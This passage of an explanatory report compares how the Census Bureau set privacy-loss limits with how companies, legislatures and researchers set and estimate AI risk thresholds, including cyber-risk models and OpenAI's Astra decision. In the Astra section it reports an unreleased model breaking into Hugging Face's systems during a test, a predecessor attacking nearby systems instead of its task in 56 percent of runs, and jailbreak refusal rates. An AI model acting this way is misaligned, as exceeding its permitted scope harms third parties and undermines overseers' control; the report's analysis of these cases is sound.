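Privacy has also become a reason to collect less data. The administration is circulating a draft rule that would leave many noncitizens out of the 2030 count and drop the questions on race and ethnicity from the census form. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, the Bureau justifies reconsidering the race and ethnicity questions by citing the privacy of sensitive information, the lawsuits over differential privacy, and *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 Supreme Court ruling that weakened the Voting Rights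 Act.

Not asking about race would protect people's answers, but it would also end the block-level race counts that lawyers use to show that a district map discriminates. The privacy argument is weaker because the department had just prohibited the methods that let the Bureau publish those counts with some protection. Privacy is probably not the only motive, because in May, before the order, the Bureau postponed new standards for asking about race and ethnicity in the American Community Survey.

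Critics have had more reason to doubt the Bureau's independence since August. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* revealed that the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy on 19 August. The day before, the Bureau had issued a report on noncitizen voting from a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The policy change weakens a safeguard that would help the public trust the Bureau's choices under the June order, though it does not prove that politics dictated the order.

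### Which decisions belong to statisticians?

The Data Foundation separates the policy questions in the dispute from the statistical ones. Accountable officials should decide how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable, how much accuracy to give up for protection and who should bear the risk, because these are value judgments. Statisticians should find, test and document the method that meets a given risk target with the least loss of usefulness.

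By this standard, the Bureau made a mistake in how it set epsilon. At the August conference, Hart called the choice "one of those masked decisions", a policy decision presented as a technical one. Hawes agreed that finding the right balance is "inherently a policy decision." Career executives had chosen 19.61, so no elected or politically appointed official took responsibility for how much privacy risk the public would bear.

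The order corrects this only in part. Political officials have now openly put accuracy first, which the Data Foundation considers a legitimate decision for them to make. But they did not say how much error or disclosure risk is acceptable. Instead, they banned a class of methods, a choice the Data Foundation assigns to statisticians. The ban applies even where noise would give smaller errors than rounding at the same level of protection, so a preference for accuracy alone cannot justify it.

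The Data Foundation itself reads the order more charitably, as setting a standard for how far published values may depart from collected ones, with the treatment of each method following from that standard. The foundation acknowledges that the boundary is unclear, partly because the law leaves the choice of appropriate methods to the agencies. This reading also does not easily explain why probabilistic rounding, which alters values at random, remains legal for some products.

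The division is not exact. Dividing a privacy-loss budget among tables looks like statistical work, but it also determines whose figures will be accurate. Merging small counties until their figures are safe to publish will raise the same problem, because somebody has to decide which communities lose their own statistics.

Congress has provided for a more systematic approach in a law on evidence-based policymaking, which directs the Office of Management and Budget to issue a rule setting standards for rating how sensitive each data product is, with public risk assessments to support decisions about release. The Office had not issued the rule by July 2026 and had scheduled a draft for August. At the August conference, the Bureau left open how it would measure the disclosure risk that remains after coarsening and suppression, now that it no longer has an epsilon to report.

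## 2023 to 2026: who has set thresholds for AI

A committee of officials chose epsilon for the 2020 census, and five years later a cabinet secretary banned the method. Many more groups set limits on AI. Companies decide in their own policies when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, legislatures have set a few numeric thresholds in law, and governments have made voluntary agreements with companies. None of these policies, laws or agreements sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

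### Companies write their own limits

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, when no law required one. It graded the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if the grade was high or lower.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose their own thresholds but agreed to seek outside advice, including from their home governments where appropriate.

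Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The paper also compares how three leading companies limit the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

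| Company and policy | Limit on cyberattack capability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws |
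| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if few criminals could access it. Google DeepMind does not give a number for "severe scale", so an outsider cannot check whether a model has reached it.

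Anthropic's previous policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off defining a threshold. The February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tests for the ability. Anthropic thus gave up an unfinished commitment to set a threshold, rather than loosening an existing one.

Anterola and colleagues worry that thresholds this different could let a company release models faster than its rivals while appearing just as careful, which could give the rivals a reason to relax their own rules. Companies also recognize the problem. Anthropic calls safety a "collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework protects society only if other developers take similar precautions.

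### The numbers in the law

Legislatures have written two kinds of numeric threshold into AI law. The European Union set its threshold as an amount of computing power, and California and New York set theirs as an amount of harm.

| Law | Number | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
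| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Defines the "catastrophic risk" that a large developer's published framework must address |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same amounts | Defines the harms that developers must work to prevent |

Exceeding the EU number brings extra duties but does not stop a release. A developer whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the number as technology develops.

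The California number measures severity. Suppose that two models could each contribute to a disaster that kills 60 people, with a chance of 1 in 20 per year for the first model and 1 in 10 million for the second. On average, the first would cause three deaths a year and the second about one every 170,000 years. Both disasters are large enough to count as catastrophic. The law covers only a risk that is "foreseeable and material", which presumably excludes the second model, but it doesn't specify how probable a disaster must be for the risk to be material.

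The definition also counts harm per incident. If criminals used a model to commit a million separate frauds of $5,000 each, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is at least 40 times California's threshold for victims and 200 times its threshold for damage, although OpenAI adds that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU rules, but the older framework remains the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks.

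### What the EU leaves companies to decide

The AI Act doesn't define an acceptable level of systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, asks each company to define its own.

For every systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must set measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company decides in advance what would change its assessment. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and for future changes. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take steps to reduce it before going further, which can mean delaying or withdrawing the model.

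Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a public authority can at least question the reasoning. But two companies could choose very different levels of acceptable risk and both follow the Code, if each justified its choice.

California's law also relies on frameworks that companies write themselves. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. If a company materially changes its framework, however, the law requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

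### How regulators set limits for aircraft and reactors

Older industries show what it looks like when a public authority sets the acceptable probability. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours came from a short calculation, which European certification guidance, known as AMC 25.1309, sets out:

1. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
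2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about 10 percent of these, or one accident per 10 million flight-hours.
3. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse than this.
4. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them. One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion.

The third step is a value judgment, because regulators could have demanded safer aircraft or accepted more dangerous ones. The fourth is a technical convenience, similar to dividing a privacy-loss budget among tables, and the guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. Since each step is public, critics can challenge the value judgment without disputing the engineering, or vice versa.

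Britain set its nuclear limits more openly. A public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor recommended that the safety regulator publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, invited public comments and issued a revised version in 1992. Officials, not the companies that ran reactors, set the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year.

An AI regulator could make a similar value judgment, for instance that AI should not add more than a given amount to the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. But it could not copy the rest of the aviation calculation, because there is no comparable record of AI accidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any large training run continues, ideally a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other dangerous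 industries. It also warns that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of ability.

That difficulty makes it harder to check whether a model meets a limit, but a government or company can still state how much risk it would accept.

### How company frameworks score against other industries

Stelling and colleagues assessed for the nonprofit SaferAI how far the twelve company frameworks follow risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each framework on 65 criteria and published quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

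Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no tolerance still has one, but it is implicit in the company's choice of safeguards and so is hard for outsiders to examine. They also argue that without a stated tolerance, nobody can see when the company's standards slip.

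Both problems have parallels in the census. For 2020, the Bureau aimed for the lowest epsilon that would meet data users' needs, but it didn't state how much privacy risk was acceptable. When it raised epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 in two months, though, anyone could see the change. A company that promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level can accept more risk without changing the wording of its promise.

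The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve received no points for involving internal auditors.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. It would score 75 percent on governance, where the median was 20 percent, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, where the median was 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. If so, companies could establish who makes decisions and who checks them long before anyone can measure AI risk well.

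The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The scoring involves judgment, and the standard comes from an earlier paper that shares authors with the assessment. Low scores may also be normal in a field this young. These limitations do little to weaken the finding about risk tolerance, because readers can check the frameworks themselves for a stated maximum risk.

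### Who experts think should choose

In September and October 2024, researchers from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements about AI thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of the 166 who took part.

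They generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also expected conflicts of interest. For example, they thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

The experts agreed less on more specific questions. They thought thresholds needed a justification but disagreed about what should count as one. The survey's options included expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis, limits from other industries and public preferences. They also disagreed about the role of compute thresholds. Some liked that outsiders can verify them, while others thought developers could get around them and that they would soon be out of date. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

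The survey is stronger evidence for shared decisions than for thresholds. It included no direct question about whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and some participants volunteered doubts that they are. The respondents were experts, not members of the public who would bear the risk, although the team ran a separate public consultation.

The census decision also fell short of the experts' standard because, although the Bureau consulted widely, a committee of its own officials chose epsilon. But those officials had no financial interest in a higher epsilon, whereas an AI company loses money when its own threshold delays a product.

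### When a model reached OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI made its rules more flexible before they were seriously tested. Its April 2025 framework graded models by their capability instead of by the risk remaining after safeguards. A model at the High level could go on sale once OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The old and new rules are hard to compare exactly, because safeguards could also have lowered a dangerous model's grade under the old one. But the new rule replaced a definite maximum for the remaining risk with OpenAI's judgment of whether the safeguards were sufficient.

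If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI had not yet written.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It made the announcement within a day of reaching that conclusion. Most experts in the 2024 survey had wanted companies to disclose when a model crosses such a threshold. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest under monitoring.

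Some training had already slowed because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other tasks had to wait for more secure computer systems. Monitoring the models added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

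OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

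Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule began to apply, which the framework's wording leaves open. If it applied from the official rating, OpenAI complied, because it had safeguards ready by then. If it applied from 7 August, when the company began to treat Astra as possibly Critical, OpenAI complied only in part, because some development continued. Under the framework, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

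A threshold that a company sets for itself can still change what the company does. Because of its threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, paid for extra monitoring and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold could not show that the remaining risk was low enough. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though other filters might have caught it. In another test, which gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task, the predecessor tried in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too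 low for release, so an outsider can see that Astra is safer than the previous model but not whether it is safe enough.

In August, OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels that were only hypothetical when it was written. It is reasonable to revise a policy once real models replace hypothetical ones. But OpenAI is changing its highest limit just as its products reach that limit, and only the company can approve the new version.

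### Agreements without limits

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In early August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to agree on how the government would review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it.

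The Census Bureau's secrecy about its swap rates had the same drawback, but swapping at least needed secrecy to work. It may be reasonable to hide the exact questions in a safety test, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know what counts as failing.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a public agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was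 less impressed, using the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the message to companies.

Independent auditors could do much to establish whether companies keep their promises, but they need a standard to check against. A standard for internal controls can specify who must approve a release without specifying how much risk they may approve.

### Separating the value choice from the technique

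The Data Foundation recommended that officials decide how much risk is acceptable in the census and that experts find the method. AI law often reverses these roles. EU legislators chose a technical measure, 10^25 operations, and left companies to decide which risks are acceptable. California's legislature made part of the decision about acceptable risk by defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but it set no probability. Engineers therefore have no official target, and company executives choose both the target and the method.

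The two jobs are also harder to separate in AI. Once officials had chosen a privacy guarantee, statisticians could prove that a method met it. In AI, the wording of a seemingly technical definition affects how much danger the public faces, as when a model is deemed "Critical" if it can attack "many" well-protected systems instead of "some." Legislators could not write every such definition, but they could state the maximum risk that the definitions are meant to enforce, as regulators do for aircraft and reactors.

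### Do these limits last?

Institutions in both fields have quickly changed the limits they set for themselves. The Census Bureau more than tripled its total epsilon between October 2019 and June 2021. OpenAI replaced its release rule after 16 months and began rewriting it again 16 months later. Some of these changes reflected better knowledge, and a limit that nobody can revise would soon be useless in such a fast-moving field. But the pressure was mostly toward looser limits, since data users pressed the Bureau for more accuracy and competition pushes AI companies to release models sooner.

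A later administration could reverse the Commerce Department's ban on noise just as fast. The White House accord is even weaker, because it is voluntary and a future president could ignore it.

A statute is more durable, but the part that lasts may be the duty it sets rather than the number. Section 9 of the census law outlasted suppression, swapping and differential privacy because it set a duty and left the method open. This also let officials choose an epsilon of 19.61 without asking Congress. California's limits are in a statute, so neither a company nor a governor can change them alone, though Congress could override them.

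A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act was before Congress in June 2026. The same week, OpenAI proposed its own federal framework, which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, calling for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. A national law could make such limits last longer than a company policy would, but if Congress only copied the state laws, it would still not have decided what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

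## 2025 to 2026: how AI risk is calculated and compared with a limit

If a regulator set a maximum acceptable risk for AI, somebody would have to estimate how much risk a particular model adds. Researchers have proposed two main methods. SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the company frameworks, starts with specific kinds of attack and estimates the yearly damage from each. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, would link the causes of harm in a network of probabilities and update it as evidence arrives. Both methods need experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured.

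### From an attack to a yearly cost

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
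3. Estimate these factors for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past incidents.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

The following table uses invented figures for one kind of cyberattack.

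| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 14 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $147 million |

No factor rises by more than 40 percent, but the damage nearly triples because the increases multiply. Risk analysts call the added damage, here $97 million a year, the marginal risk.

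The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the earlier steps worked. If an attack has three necessary steps, with chances of 50, 40 and 25 percent, it succeeds 5 percent of the time. If attackers have two independent ways to complete a step, with chances of 30 and 20 percent, they fail only when both ways fail, so they complete the step 44 percent of the time.

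Experts help choose the scenarios and check the figures for a world without AI. The SaferAI team tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test was small, but it suggests experts can catch errors when they have past attacks to compare the figures with.

Estimating the effect of AI is harder. The team takes tasks of increasing difficulty from a standard test of hacking skill. For each task, the experts imagine an AI model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely criminals using that model would be to succeed at a given step. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their estimates.

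A computer turns the revised answers into a range of estimates for yearly damage. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. If damage exceeds $1 billion in 10 percent of the draws, analysts can report a 10 percent probability of exceeding that limit. However, the draws reflect the experts' uncertainty about average values, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues therefore expect the method to underestimate risks that come mostly from rare disasters, and recommend modelling those separately.

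### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. These nine covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a small firm's files and demand payment. Even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round. To cover more scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

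For the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts also disagreed with each other, most of all about quantities and about the most capable AI models. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

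The team estimated that the best AI models of late 2025 had increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The finding that the risk increased is more credible than the estimates of how much it increased, and the team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet.

### Updating a network of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley team's proposal, recommends Bayesian networks, which researchers already use to study rare events such as ship collisions and chemical plant accidents. Each node in such a network is a variable with several possible states, and each link shows that the state of one variable affects how likely each state of another is.

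To build a network, analysts break a threshold into measurable variables, decide which ones affect which, and assign starting probabilities from data and expert opinion. Suppose they want to know whether a new AI model will cause a sharp rise in losses from phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords. Experts think there is a 30 percent chance that the model can write expert-level phishing messages. They put the chance of a sharp rise at 60 percent if it can and 10 percent if it can't. With these invented figures, the overall chance is

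0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25 percent.

The model then passes a test that 90 percent of capable models and 20 percent of other models would pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises from 30 to 66 percent, and the chance of a sharp rise in losses from 25 to 43 percent. If a regulator had set a limit of one in three, the model would now exceed it. If analysts had instead seen losses rise sharply before anyone ran the test, they would have put the chance that the model was capable at 72 percent.

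When data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from observed cases, and assigning more cases to more confident experts. Suppose an expert's estimate is 30 percent and analysts give it the weight of 10 cases. If the event happens in 12 of 20 real cases, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 50 percent. With a weight of 100 cases, the combined estimate would be 35 percent. But an expert's confidence is a doubtful guide to the right weight. In SaferAI's cyber study, some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others barely widened theirs.

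A network also needs constant maintenance, and Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts have to review its structure as well as its numbers. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats in the reports that analysts use as data. They see cybercrime as a good place to start because it has more data than other AI risks.

SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, but its result is an amount of damage per year. The Berkeley network could instead give the probability that risk has reached a level such as "intolerable". Someone still has to define that level, which Jackson and colleagues call a "societal, not statistical" challenge.

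Members of both teams helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper reports no consensus on which methods are best, although the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" ones. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for an AI model that people use for almost anything.

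### A $1 billion limit for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues used SaferAI's approach to compare an AI model's estimated harm with a limit. For each of ten kinds of cybercrime, they calculated

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. They then added up the extra harm from AI.

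The calculation started from an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines British and American crime surveys with figures on security spending. By comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.

Anterola and colleagues estimated the effect of giving the public access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The table combines their four kinds of elite attack into one row.

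| Kind of crime | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
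| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Elite attacks | $90 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and $10,000 of harm per success. AI adds 20 percent, or 16 million attempts, of which 12 percent succeed, so the added harm is $19.2 billion a year (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000).

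The limit is $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. To stay within it, a company would have to reduce exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of what public access creates. Dividing $1 billion by the rounded 1.5 percent gives an added harm of about $67 billion.

Exposure means the harm under a given release condition compared with the harm under public access. Because it measures harm rather than the share of users, a company could turn away 99 percent of its customers and still miss the target if the remaining 1 percent included most of the criminals.

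Because every figure is proportional to the baseline, redoing the sum for both ends of the interval is simple.

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Added harm with public access | Exposure that keeps it to $1 billion | Added harm if only vetted users have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | $0.06 billion |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | $0.32 billion |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% | $0.63 billion |

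The estimated risk with public access ranges from 14 to 136 times the limit across the rows. With vetted access, it stays below the limit in every row, but in the last row it is more than half the limit. The interval covers only uncertainty about the baseline, and most of the other inputs are guesses.

### Which inputs are guesses?

Apart from the baseline, only the 60 percent success rate against large firms comes from a direct measurement of the AI model, which completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose the other success rates, the numbers of extra attempts, and the division of the $500 billion among kinds of crime. They set the baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so the rows are not independent evidence.

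The effects of the release conditions are guesses too. Anterola and colleagues assume that downloadable weights double the exposure of public access and that safety filters cut it to about 58 percent. They assume that vetted access cuts exposure to 0.1 percent for low-skilled criminals but only to 9 percent for hostile states, which can pose as legitimate customers. They call these values audit targets and do not claim that any company's safeguards achieve them.

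One can test some of the guesses by changing them.

| Assumption | Added harm with public access | Exposure that keeps it to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| AI also raises the success rate of attempts criminals would have made anyway | $164 billion | 0.6% |
| AI used in defence cancels half of the added harm in the first four rows | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| AI used in defence cancels all of it | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |
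| The AI model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |

In the second row, the new success rates apply to existing attempts as well as extra ones, except for elite attacks. Anterola and colleagues apply them only to the extra attempts. Their general formula allows for both, and this choice alone changes the answer by a factor of more than two.

The last row poses the biggest problem for their calculation. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the result of the simulated attack doesn't affect those estimates. A publicly available model that always failed the attack would therefore still exceed the limit fifty times over. Either AI models already on public sale were far above the limit, or the guesses about common crime are much too high. Crime statistics may not show which is true soon, because an extra $50 billion a year would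 be hard to detect when estimates of the total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The conclusion about public access is still fairly robust. With a $500 billion baseline, the added harm would fall below $1 billion only if AI increased cybercrime by less than 0.2 percent. The 1.5 percent target is much less reliable, because reasonable changes to the inputs make it several times higher or lower.

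### Why biology has no number

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm from one is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but there is no record of past attacks to correct them against.

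Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while an attack also requires practical work. Since the probabilities of completing each stage multiply, the hardest stage matters most. If AI raised the chance of completing an early stage from 50 to 100 percent, and the later stages together still had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of overall success would rise only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on the practical barriers for long, because new AI tools and laboratory automation are weakening them.

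A series of trials by Anthropic comes closest to testing the whole process, but other researchers cannot repeat them. Help from Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82. Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the company published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

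Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence a numeric limit would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

They also avoid estimating harm from AI that automates AI research, because it has no precedent. They instead propose a limit on speed, which a company would cross if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend.

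### Tests that AI models outgrow

The 60 percent figure comes from a simulated attack on a test network that imitates a company's computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and no model released before 2026 had completed them all. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in 2 of 10.

The average number of completed steps doubled in about five months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 of the 32 steps, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and the two spring models reached 22. Anterola and colleagues caution that results on a test network do not directly show how often real attacks would succeed.

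Other tests are already out of date, because a test can't show which new models are more dangerous once they all pass it. In 2025, Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, partly because the best models still failed many of them. The Claude model they used as a reference had solved 55 percent. By July 2026 the best score was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy.

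A perfect score would raise the success rate against large firms from 60 to 100 percent, but the estimated added harm would rise only from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion because extra attempts against those firms would stay at 10 percent. The permitted exposure would fall to about 1.3 percent.

If attacks become cheap and need no human help, the number of attempts may change most. If AI doubled the attempts against large firms and every extra attempt succeeded, those two rows alone would add $300 billion. This is an extreme case, because real companies defend themselves, but it shows that the result can depend heavily on the number of attempts, which the test network doesn't measure. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attacks could come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

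### Why these estimates are weaker than epsilon

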